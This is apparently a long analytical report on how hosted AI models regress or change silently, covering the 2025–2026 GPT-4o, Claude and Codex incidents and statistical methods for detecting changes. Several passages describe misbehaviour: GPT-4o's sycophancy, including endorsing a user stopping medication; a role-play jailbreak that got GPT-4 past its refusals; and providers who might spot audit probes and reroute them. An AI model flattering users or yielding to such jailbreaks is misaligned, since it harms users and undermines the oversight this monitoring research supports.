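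Updated models sometimes fail surprisingly easy questions that their predecessors answered correctly. Sheng and Lu, who compared small open models, give the example of a teacher who teaches five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday. Qwen 2.5 calculated her weekly income correctly. Its successor, Qwen 3, gave the income for 13 classes, apparently because it counted the weekday classes once instead of five times. Sheng and Lu also looked for warning signs, such as low confidence or a large shift in the model's probabilities, that would identify such questions in advance. The sign that worked best depended on the task and the update.

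Some apparent flips are noise, because a model that guesses on a four-option question will be right a quarter of the time and may well be wrong on the next attempt. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) gives a formula for estimating how many flips are due to guessing. If a model answers 800 of 1,000 such questions correctly and gets 200 wrong, about 67 of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses. If the next version gets 30% of all questions wrong, about 20 of those lucky answers will become negative flips, although the model has forgotten nothing.

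Repeated runs are a more direct check. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked small open models each of 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, 329 questions appeared to change between right and wrong in a single run of each version, but 83 of them showed no reliable change over ten runs. Between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, and Cacioli classed 15.3% of the questions as reliably better and 12.7% as reliably worse. The evidence for the losses is weaker, because their number was within the range Cacioli got by randomly shuffling the version labels. Yu and colleagues also repeated some of their tests and found that overall scores hardly changed, but individual grades could still have changed from run to run, so part of the 2.3% for Gemini could be noise.

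### What each complaint needs as evidence

To show that two versions of a model answer differently, a tester has to send both the same prompts under the same settings, more than once. In an opinion survey in the 2023 study, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between the March and June versions. When Chen and colleagues ran each version twice, the answers differed between runs on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so the change between versions was clearly larger than the variation within either.

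A loss of capability is much harder to establish than a change in behaviour. The tester has to try seriously to recover the old performance by varying the prompts, giving the model room to reason, and ignoring formatting when grading. The test also mustn't reward a model for always giving the same answer. One reliable way of recovering the old performance is enough to refute the claim of a loss. If every attempt fails, the ability may be gone, or the tester may not have found the right prompt yet.

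This matters for safety, where people may want a model to lose a capability. Chen and colleagues put 100 sensitive questions to GPT-4, which answered 21% of them directly in March and 5% in June. They then asked the same questions using a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. It told GPT-4 to play an amoral chatbot in a story, and the model answered 78% in March and 31% in June. OpenAI had made the model harder to misuse, but the June version could still answer many questions that it normally refused.

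To show that a model has regressed, users need only their own task, with their prompts and software unchanged, and a record of how the old version did. They don't have to know whether the model lost an ability or just added a stray formatting mark. The finding may not apply to anyone else, and the developer may have intended the change. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the opinion questions in March and 22.1% in June, often declining because an AI has no personal opinions. That was a serious regression for a researcher who used GPT-4 to study the opinions that models express, though OpenAI may have regarded it as an improvement. A model can also regress on one task while its average score rises. In Cacioli's tests, Qwen 3 beat Qwen 2.5 overall but did worse on law, so a law firm that upgraded could have had good reason to want the old version back.

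## Documented regressions under an unchanged model name

The 2023 dispute about GPT-4 concerned two dated snapshots that researchers could test side by side. A regression is harder to establish when the name stays the same and the old version is gone. Most confirmed cases are known because users complained and the company then investigated and published its findings.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial on its own.

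One of the changes added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Adding a signal can change what a model learns even if the existing signals stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up a fifth of the total reward, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up two fifths, the flattering answer does, at 0.72 to 0.68. OpenAI believes that something like this happened, and that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping *sycophancy* (telling people what they want to hear) in check.

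The new version did well in OpenAI's standing tests, and the small group of users who tried it in the A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests that decided whether to release a model measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and released the update. The A/B test was a weak check on this update because it also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model trained to collect thumbs-up was likely to do well on it.

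Users noticed within days. The model flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it edited the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was therefore in use for four or five days, in a product that 500 million people used each week.

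In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it put more weight on the combination of changes and called this an "early assessment". OpenAI did not report any experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so nobody outside the company knows how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contributed.

OpenAI did disclose the update in its release notes. The entry for 25 April mentions "subtle changes" to the way GPT-4o responds, meant to make it more proactive and better at guiding conversations. OpenAI later conceded that the notes had contained too little information, and that it had not announced the update more prominently because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future and explain their known limitations. It also promised to test for sycophancy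 before each release, and to block a release over behavioural problems even when the A/B results look good.

### Claude's serving faults, August and September 2025

GPT-4o got worse because OpenAI changed its weights. A few months later, three separate faults in how Anthropic served Claude made it worse for some users, although its weights stayed the same.

The first was the routing error of 5 August, which initially affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Even so, about 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the fault had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A small share of requests can affect many people if each of them sends a lot. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of going wrong, someone who sent 45 would have a 30% chance of at least one bad answer. The actual chances weren't independent, because Anthropic's routing tended to keep a user on the same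 server, so some people got one bad answer after another while others had no trouble. The share of requests misrouted also varied with where customers bought access, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic on Amazon's cloud service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

The second fault, which began on 25 August, was the server setting that put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and caused obvious syntax errors in code. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes Anthropic's notice that Opus 4.1 was affected for 56.5 hours. Sonnet 4 had the same problem until 2 September.

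The third fault also concerned the choice of the next token. Anthropic's models are too large for one chip, so the probabilities of the possible tokens are spread over many, and finding the most probable ones takes time. Anthropic used a fast approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among very improbable tokens, but a bug in the compiler (the program that translates the code into instructions for the chip) sometimes made it drop the most probable token. In December 2024 Anthropic noticed tokens going missing and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. They had fixed a different problem, and removing the workaround exposed the compiler bug.

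Anthropic normally checks such changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and tests them on a small group of users first. These checks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If the software picks one wrong word in a long calculation, Claude may correct the error and still reach the right answer, so its benchmark score hardly changes.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. Reports rose sharply on 29 August, when the traffic change made the routing error much more common, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two. The symptoms also differed between platforms, and the company's privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read.

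The compiler bug was especially hard to find. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, and the fault could depend on whether the engineers had debugging tools switched on. They first saw the fault in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. User reports then led them to Opus 3, where they reversed the change on 12 September. They never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but removed the change there as a precaution, so it remains uncertain whether that model was affected.

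It is also unclear exactly when the routing error ended. On 9 September, Anthropic announced on its status page (*Model output quality*, 2025) that it had resolved a fault affecting Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September. According to the fuller account it published on 17 September, it deployed the routing fix on 4 September but did not finish the rollout until 16 September on its own platform and 18 September on Amazon's. A researcher who relied on the first notice could have treated tests from the following week as tests of a repaired system.

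Anthropic promised evaluations that distinguish working set-ups from broken ones more reliably, and said it would run them continuously on the servers customers use. It also denied ever lowering quality because of demand or server load. Willison found the case notable because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Anthropic traced the next confirmed decline to three changes in Claude Code's harness and default settings. Anthropic's API was unaffected, so evaluations that send questions directly to it would not have caught the decline.

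| Change | In effect | Models | Who was exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Users who kept the default |
| Earlier reasoning deleted at every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Users who resumed a session after more than an hour |
| Word limits added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Potentially everyone |

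Anthropic made the first change because, at high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort was much faster but gave slightly worse results on most tasks, and Anthropic decided to accept that. Users disagreed with the decision. The company tried making the setting easier to find, but most people left it on medium, and on 7 April it reversed the change.

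The second change was meant to save computation but had a bug. Claude Code sends the conversation so far to the model with every request. To avoid reprocessing it each time, Anthropic stores a processed copy, which it deletes if the user is inactive for a while. The next request then has to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic decided that when a user returned after more than an hour, Claude Code should drop the model's old reasoning once to shorten that request. Instead, the program dropped it again at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude still had a record of its earlier actions, but not of the reasoning behind them. The repeated deletions also meant that the stored copy no longer matched the conversation, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

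This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, which few tests would have included. Two unrelated experiments also hid it. One ran only on Anthropic's internal systems. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the version that customers had. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause. It later had its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it was also given the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

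The third change was the instruction to keep final answers short and write no more than 25 words between tool calls. Anthropic's tests before release had found no harm. The 3% drop on one evaluation appeared only during the investigation, when the company used a wider set of evaluations and ran *ablations*, which means removing one line of a prompt at a time and repeating the tests. Anthropic did not publish the size of that evaluation or the results of the others, so outsiders can't judge how much of the drop was noise. The figure also covers only the effect of the prompt, not the whole decline.

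Only the first two of the three changes overlapped, from 26 March to 7 April, but to users all three looked like one vague decline that lasted almost seven weeks. Someone who had set the effort to high and always finished work in one sitting would have seen nothing wrong until 16 April. Someone who often came back to old sessions would have found the assistant forgetful for two weeks, better for six days and then worse again in a different way. The word limits took effect on the same day that Opus 4.7 was released, so users could easily have blamed the new model. Users who compared notes disagreed about when the trouble had begun and what it was, and it would have been reasonable to suspect that some were imagining it.

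InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 of her session files and found that Claude had shifted from reading code before changing it to editing straight away. This is consistent with a model reasoning less or losing its earlier reasoning, although Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything she claimed. In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, Nolan (2026) reports that the head of the security company TrustedSec said his team had measured a 47% fall in code quality. That figure combined defects, security problems and the share of tasks completed, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how they were combined. Nolan also cites a test by the company Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a security flaw in 52% of coding tasks and the older Opus 4.1 did so in 51%, which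 is little evidence that Claude had recently got worse.

Nolan writes that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong, then said that it had made some of the changes for users' benefit. By the time it published its full account on 23 April, many users suspected that it was rationing scarce computing power. Anthropic acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but maintained that the faults had specific technical causes. The suspicion was understandable, because all three changes were meant to reduce the amount of text the model had to process or write. But they would also make the product faster, which was Anthropic's stated reason for the first two, and the bug in the second probably increased the company's costs.

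Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the exact version customers have, to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to gradually release any change that might make the model less capable. InfoQ reports that one Reddit user claimed the prompt still contained instructions to be brief after the announced reversal.

### A fault that outlasted an investigation

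OpenAI's investigation of its coding assistant Codex in October 2025 was more thorough than most. According to Tibo, the team traced complaints to the exact hardware involved and reviewed more than 100 reports a day. It compared the text reaching the model across months of software versions and found two extra line breaks, which did not matter. It also ran evaluations on every version of the program from 0.40 onwards and found no general decline.

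The team missed a fault in one of those versions, which Fitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, traces to version 0.43.0, released on 1 October 2025. When Codex started another program on the user's computer, that program could receive different *environment variables* (background settings that affect how software runs) from the user's terminal. Some programs then fell back on another way of working without showing an error message. Fitch found that this happened only in the public releases and only on computers with certain set-ups, which may be why OpenAI didn't find it in its evaluations.

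Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, along with a way to reproduce it, and lists a fix in version 0.80.0. By then the fault had been in the program for over three months. This is Fitch's own account, but it links to the public record of Codex's code, where readers can check the dates. It shows that a careful investigation can find several real faults and still miss one, though it doesn't establish that this fault caused most of the October complaints.

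### OpenAI's promise to announce subtle updates

OpenAI has announced many small changes since May 2025. On 12 May that year, for example, it listed an edit to GPT-4o's instructions meant to make the model use its image generator when asked for a picture. But its notes also show at least two lapses in announcing changes.

The first came about five weeks after the promise, on 6 June 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, that it had deployed less than a week earlier. The snapshot was meant to improve the length of the model's answers, but OpenAI's automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags, presumably answers that its filters had marked as possibly harmful. The notes first mention the snapshot in the entry announcing its withdrawal, and OpenAI didn't explain what had caused the increase.

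The second lapse followed the cut in GPT-5.2 Thinking's default thinking time on 10 January 2026. OpenAI also shortened the Extended setting, which lets the model think for longer, by mistake. It restored the setting 25 days later, on 4 February, and the notes list both the deliberate cut and the mistake under that date. Anyone who tested the model at its Extended setting in the meantime got a weaker configuration than the name implied.

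The notes may also omit some updates. In August 2026, MegaObzor's *Бесплатным пользователям дадут безлимит на GPT-5.6 Luna* described an update meant to make GPT-5.6 Sol's answers more direct, and attributed the description to OpenAI. The update doesn't appear in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a third-party copy of the notes. OpenAI may have announced it elsewhere, but a researcher who relied only on the model notes could have missed it.

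On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna without changing its name. ChatGPT users on the free and Go plans or not signed in had been given this model only on 7 October. In its announcement, as copied by Releasebot, OpenAI promised them more concise and less flattering answers from GPT-6 but did not mention a loss of accuracy. In an addendum to the model's system card published the same day, OpenAI reported that the new version made more factual errors than the old one on all six of its measures. The addendum includes exact figures for the health tests, which Infobae reports.

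| OpenAI's test | Version of 7 October | Version of 29 October |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

The average health answer also became about 12% shorter. Most of the falls are small, and some could be partly chance. The new version's MentalHealthBench score fell by 3.05 points and has a standard error of about 0.97. If the old score was equally uncertain, the fall is a little over twice the standard error of the difference, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The new version still made fewer factual errors than the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

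In this case OpenAI's tests found the regression before or at the time of release, and the company went ahead anyway, presumably because it thought the change of style was worth the loss. OpenAI also published the results, which is much better than its handling of GPT-4o in April 2025. But it had promised to explain known limitations when it announces an update, and the note that ordinary users were most likely to see mentioned only the improvements.

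On this evidence, OpenAI has mostly kept its promise, with some lapses and some announcements that gave little detail. Nobody outside the company can be more precise, because these records would not include an update that OpenAI never mentioned.

### Which regressions become known

The known cases are a biased sample because a regression usually becomes public only if someone notices it, enough people complain, and the company finds the cause and decides to publish it. When Anthropic shared technical details about its infrastructure in 2025, it wrote that it doesn't typically share so much. Anthropic and OpenAI account for a large share of the cases here, but this doesn't show that their products are less stable than those of companies that publish less.

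Coding assistants are probably overrepresented among documented regressions, because programmers use them for hours a day and quickly find out when code doesn't run. Someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom may never learn that the answer was wrong, and has no old answer to compare it with. Few free users of ChatGPT could have noticed a two-point fall on HealthBench if OpenAI had not published it. Faults can also go unnoticed where nobody reads the model's answers. One Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that in an automated process, a drop in quality may not show until three tasks later.

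A fault that appears suddenly and lasts a few days is easier to notice and trace than one that slowly gets worse over a year. The faults in these cases lasted from a few days to about three months, but all of them were eventually found, so their durations are little evidence of how long an undiscovered fault might last.

People also notice changes that nobody explains. In August 2026, TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* reported that several users had seen the chatbot swear more. OpenAI's model notes for that month have no entry about swearing. OpenAI may have made a silent update, ChatGPT may have adapted to users who swear, or people may have just started noticing the swearing.

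## Detecting an unannounced change from outside

Outsiders can usually judge whether a hosted model has changed only from its answers. OpenAI's `system_fingerprint` changed too often to be a useful signal, and attestation needs the provider's help. A tester can still collect answers to a set of prompts, send the same prompts again later, and use a *two-sample test* to check whether both sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same system.

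### Why one odd answer proves nothing

Suppose a chatbot answers "yes" to the same question on 30 mornings in a row and then answers "no". An unchanged model that picks "no" 3% of the time has about a 40% chance of starting with 30 "yes" answers and will eventually answer "no", so the tester has learned almost nothing about whether the model changed.

A larger sample is more informative. Suppose the tester collects 50 answers in March, of which 5 are "no", and 50 in June, of which 15 are "no". To find out how easily chance could produce this gap, the tester randomly splits all 100 answers into two groups of 50 and repeats this thousands of times. The two groups will differ by ten or more "no" answers in about 2% of the splits. This procedure is a *permutation test*, and the 2% is its *p-value*. A tester who had decided beforehand to raise an alarm at any p-value below 5% would conclude that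 the system had changed.

Let P(y | x) be the probability that the earlier system gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) the same probability for the later system. The test rejects the hypothesis that P = Q only if the observed answers would be very unlikely were it true. Its *significance level* is how often it reports a change when nothing has changed, here 5%. Its *power* is how often it detects a real change.

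With long answers, the tester can't simply count how often each one appears, because a model rarely writes the same paragraph twice. Detection methods differ mainly in what they measure instead. They all need an earlier sample, so they can't detect a change that happened before anyone started collecting answers. The prompts also have to stay the same, because a monitor watching ordinary traffic could mistake a shift in prompts or users for an update. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists both kinds of shift among the things that can change in a live system.

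### Comparing the text of the answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two answers to the same prompt by lining them up and counting the positions at which they have the same token. "The cat sat down" and "the dog sat down" match at three positions out of four. The method then averages these counts in three ways and combines them:

distance = (average match within the old sample) + (average match within the new sample) − 2 × (average match between the samples).

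If answers match at 20 positions on average, both within each sample and between the two samples, the distance is zero. If the average between samples is only 15 while the average within each stays at 20, the distance is 10. A permutation test then shows whether chance could easily produce a distance that large.

In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues used 25 short prompts from Wikipedia in five languages and had five open models continue the text for up to 50 tokens. With an average of ten continuations per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that had been compressed or *watermarked* (altered to leave a detectable pattern in their text). It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. The test also detected brief fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time, even though the prompts came from Wikipedia.

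In the summer of 2024, the researchers used the test on 31 *endpoints*, each of which is one model served by one provider. All were supposed to run Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public, so the researchers could produce the reference answers themselves. Each audit cost less than $1. Eleven endpoints failed. Perplexity's failed every test, while Together AI's passed every test, and the paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI. The failures show that some providers were not serving exactly what Meta had released, but they don't show that any provider changed a model after customers started using it.

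A simpler approach is to compare features of the text, such as its length. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had language models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, and measured each text's word count, sentiment and vocabulary. They used the *Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* to compare the results. This test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 40% of the old reviews and 52% of the new ones have fewer than 100 words, and the gap is no bigger at any other length, the test statistic is 0.12. The test gives the probability of a gap at least that large if nothing has changed.

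Word count detected changes surprisingly well. The researchers mixed text from two OpenAI models in different proportions, because a model might change while a tester is still collecting answers. With 11,000 texts in each sample, word count distinguished 97% of pairs of mixtures whose proportions differed by 3 percentage points, but none that differed by 2. With 22,000 texts, it distinguished 84% of pairs that differed by 2 points. This method needs no special access, but it needs a lot of text. The two models tested are also old.

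### Comparing probabilities

A tester who wants to know when a system changed has to keep testing it, so cost matters. One public project ran a benchmark on five models four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a far cheaper method for endpoints that reveal some of the model's probabilities along with its answer.

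These endpoints return *log-probabilities*, the natural logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. A probability of 50% has a log-probability of −0.69, and 1% has one of −4.6. The tester sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log-probabilities. The tester repeats this several times, averages the values for each token, and does the same on a later date. The test statistic is the average absolute difference between the old and new averages. A permutation test is still necessary because the rounding effects that can change an answer at temperature zero also make log-probabilities fluctuate slightly.

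A one-letter prompt works because fine-tuning or compressing a model usually changes weights throughout it, which slightly shifts its probabilities on almost any input. In experiments on five small open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less, was harder to detect.

The main drawback of using log-probabilities is that many endpoints don't return them. Chauvin and colleagues sent requests to endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models from over 60 providers. Of the 710 endpoints that answered, only 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities.

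### Watching near-ties

In February 2026 a team that included several of the same researchers published Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), a method that needs only the text of the answer (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*). A *border input* is a prompt for which two or more tokens are tied, or almost tied, as the model's first choice.

Suppose that after some prompt only "red" and "blue" are serious candidates for the next token, and that the model gives both exactly the same score. An update then raises the score of "red" by 0.01. If the scores differ by d and the temperature is T, the probability of "red" is

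1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)).

| Temperature | "Red" before the update | "Red" after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.25% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 73% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 99.995% |

At a temperature of 1, a tester would need hundreds of thousands of answers to detect this change reliably. Near zero, a handful of answers is enough, because a model that used to give both "red" and "blue" now always picks "red". The prompt has to be a border input, where the top two answers are nearly tied. If "red" had led by 2 before the update and by 2.01 after it, the model would have picked "red" every time at low temperature in both cases.

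Exact ties ought to be extremely rare, but computers store scores with limited precision, so nearly equal scores can round to the same number. Small variations on the server then determine which token the model outputs. To find border inputs, where this happens, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on 73% of 131 commercial endpoints after trying up to 1,000 prompts on each, and on 78% after more prompts and extra work on reasoning models. Border inputs for one model rarely work for another, so the tester must search again for each one.

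For monitoring, the researchers took five border inputs, collected 50 reference answers to each, and then collected three new answers to each at every check. One input would not be enough, because an unchanged model with two exactly tied tokens gives the same answer three times in a row a quarter of the time, which looks like a broken tie. All five inputs do this together in only about one check in 1,000 ((1/4)⁵ = 1/1,024). B3IT therefore averages the difference between old and new answers over the five inputs.

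The two teams tested the methods on open models they had altered slightly, for example by fine-tuning them or adding random noise to the weights. They report accuracy as an *AUC*, the probability that a method scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | What the tester needs to see | AUC | Cost of hourly monitoring for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
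| 100 algebra questions from a benchmark | Text | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Text | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| B3IT | Text | 0.9 | $2.20 |

The first three results come from the 2025 study and the last from the 2026 study, which used more models and a wider range of changes, so small differences in AUC mean little. The costs aren't fully comparable either. The first three cover one round of questions an hour, although the tests used ten rounds per sample. B3IT's covers a complete check every hour. Model Equality Testing also does better at temperature zero, where the 2026 study measured an AUC of 0.88 at $67 a year. The methods differ most clearly in cost, and the two newer ones are cheap enough for a small research group to monitor hundreds of endpoints.

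### The survey of 189 endpoints

In a 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues used log-probability tracking to monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers. They queried the endpoints hourly for more than four months in the second half of the year, though not every endpoint for the whole period. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Combined observation time (years) | Changes per endpoint per year |
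|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure (Microsoft) | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **37** | **189** | **42.8** | **0.86** |

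Two of the changes on free endpoints also appeared on the paid versions, so there may have been slightly fewer than 37 separate changes. The researchers asked some providers about the earlier ones. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 were to models with public weights. A provider can change the numerical precision, serving software or hardware even though the weights stay the same, so these models may be less stable than customers expect. The other three suspected changes included one to xAI's Grok 4 and one to GPT-4o on Azure.

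These figures don't show that closed models are more stable. Most of the endpoints served open models, and OpenAI, xAI and Azure together accounted for only about a quarter of the observation time. The method also excludes any endpoint that doesn't return log-probabilities. Neither Anthropic nor Google is among the ten providers, so the survey could not have detected the faults in Claude's servers in August and September 2025, even though the survey was running at the time. Providers can also restrict access further. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made one-token requests impossible there, though they still worked on OpenAI's own API.

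The survey found no suspected changes at OpenAI. It detected none between June and December 2025 in the snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, which returned 129 different fingerprints in two months of 2026. Although the periods differ, this fits the view that most of the fingerprints reflected routine differences between servers.

A smaller trial of B3IT followed 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight of them, which gives some support to the idea that changes are common. The researchers favoured cheap endpoints, so the result may not apply to more expensive models.

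### False alarms

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm on one unchanged model in 20, which may be acceptable if the tester runs it once. Someone who tests an unchanged model every day for a year should expect about 18 false alarms (365 × 0.05). If the daily tests are independent, the first false alarm will probably come within two weeks. Daily tests of 189 unchanged endpoints would raise more than 3,400 false alarms a year, and 37 real changes would be hard to find among that many.

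The tester could divide the 5% threshold by 365, which keeps the chance of any false alarm during the year to at most 5%. But the tester then needs much stronger evidence each day and has to decide in advance how many tests to run.

*Sequential tests* avoid this by adding up evidence over time. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use a method based on betting. The tester starts with an imaginary dollar, sends the same prompt to the old and new versions, and has a program score both answers from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. Before seeing the scores, the tester bets on how they will differ. After prompt t, the tester's money is

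W(t) = W(t−1) × (1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)),

where φ is a small neural network trained on the earlier scores to make the money grow as fast as possible. If the two versions behave alike, gains and losses cancel out on average and no betting strategy can expect a profit. A result called Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of the money ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can check after every prompt, continue for as long as necessary, and raise an alarm at $20, with a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole test instead of 5% each day.

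If the model has changed and the bets earn an average of 1% per prompt, a dollar becomes $20 after about 300 prompts. Richter and colleagues tested this on three open models whose safety training they had removed by fine-tuning. The test detected the change within 2,000 prompts almost 80% of the time, even for the altered versions that behaved most like the original Llama 3. Its false alarm rate stayed below 5%. They also added a tolerance setting, which shrinks every bet's return slightly so that small differences in behaviour don't trigger an alarm. The method needs the old version's answer to every prompt, so if the provider has withdrawn that version, the tester can use only answers collected beforehand.

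Another approach is to measure how much an endpoint normally fluctuates. In the survey, the researchers compared each period of 24 hourly samples with the previous 24, and kept a running average and standard deviation of the differences. They reported a change only when a difference was at least 12 standard deviations above the average and also greater than 1.0. The second condition excluded tiny shifts on very stable endpoints. Such a strict rule makes false alarms from ordinary noise unlikely, but it must also have missed some real changes.

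A test that compares new samples with a running average would be especially likely to miss slow changes. If a provider changed a model a little each day for three months, neighbouring days would look almost identical, and the average would adjust to the drift. Comparing each new sample with one from the first day would eventually reveal the change. Chauvin and colleagues suggest trying CUSUM, a method from 1954 that adds up small deviations until the total is large enough to raise an alarm. A tester who waits for more evidence gets fewer false alarms but detects real changes later.

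### Limits of detection

A detected change may be harmless, so someone still has to test whether it is for the worse. On one Chutes endpoint, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which the researchers think was a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship (R² = 0.39) between their distance measure and the accuracy of the code the models wrote. In some cases, two systems wrote very different answers that were nearly all wrong.

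Harmful changes can also escape detection, especially if they affect only some requests. Anthropic's routing error initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. If the misrouted requests had been spread evenly, one probe an hour for a day would have had an 18% chance of including one, and a single unusual result would hardly have moved the average. The bug that made Claude Code discard its earlier reasoning was in the harness and appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so one-token requests to the API could not have detected it. API probes may also miss changes to a separate chat product. In 2025 xAI served an altered system prompt three times to people using Grok on the social network X. It blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a faulty update.

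A provider could also recognise the probes and send them to the old system. Repeated requests for one token after the letter "x" would be easy to spot, though getting caught rerouting them would probably embarrass a provider more than an unannounced update would. Ristea and Mavroudis cite earlier work that found tests of a model's output unreliable against subtle substitutions. Passing the test in *Model Equality Testing* doesn't rule out such a substitution either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used that test to check resellers that claim to offer well-known models, and warns that a pass covers only the prompts tested and doesn't certify that the reseller is honest.

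None of these methods identifies the cause of a change. New weights, different chips and an edited system prompt can all shift the same probabilities, and the direction of the shift can be misleading. Dima and colleagues edited a model's system prompt to tell it to ignore a line that called it the "darkest and saddest" model ever. The average sentiment of its book reviews fell from 0.58 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1. Calling it the "brightest and happiest" also lowered the average, to 0.48. The test detected both changes, but a tester who saw only the reviews would probably have guessed wrong about the second.

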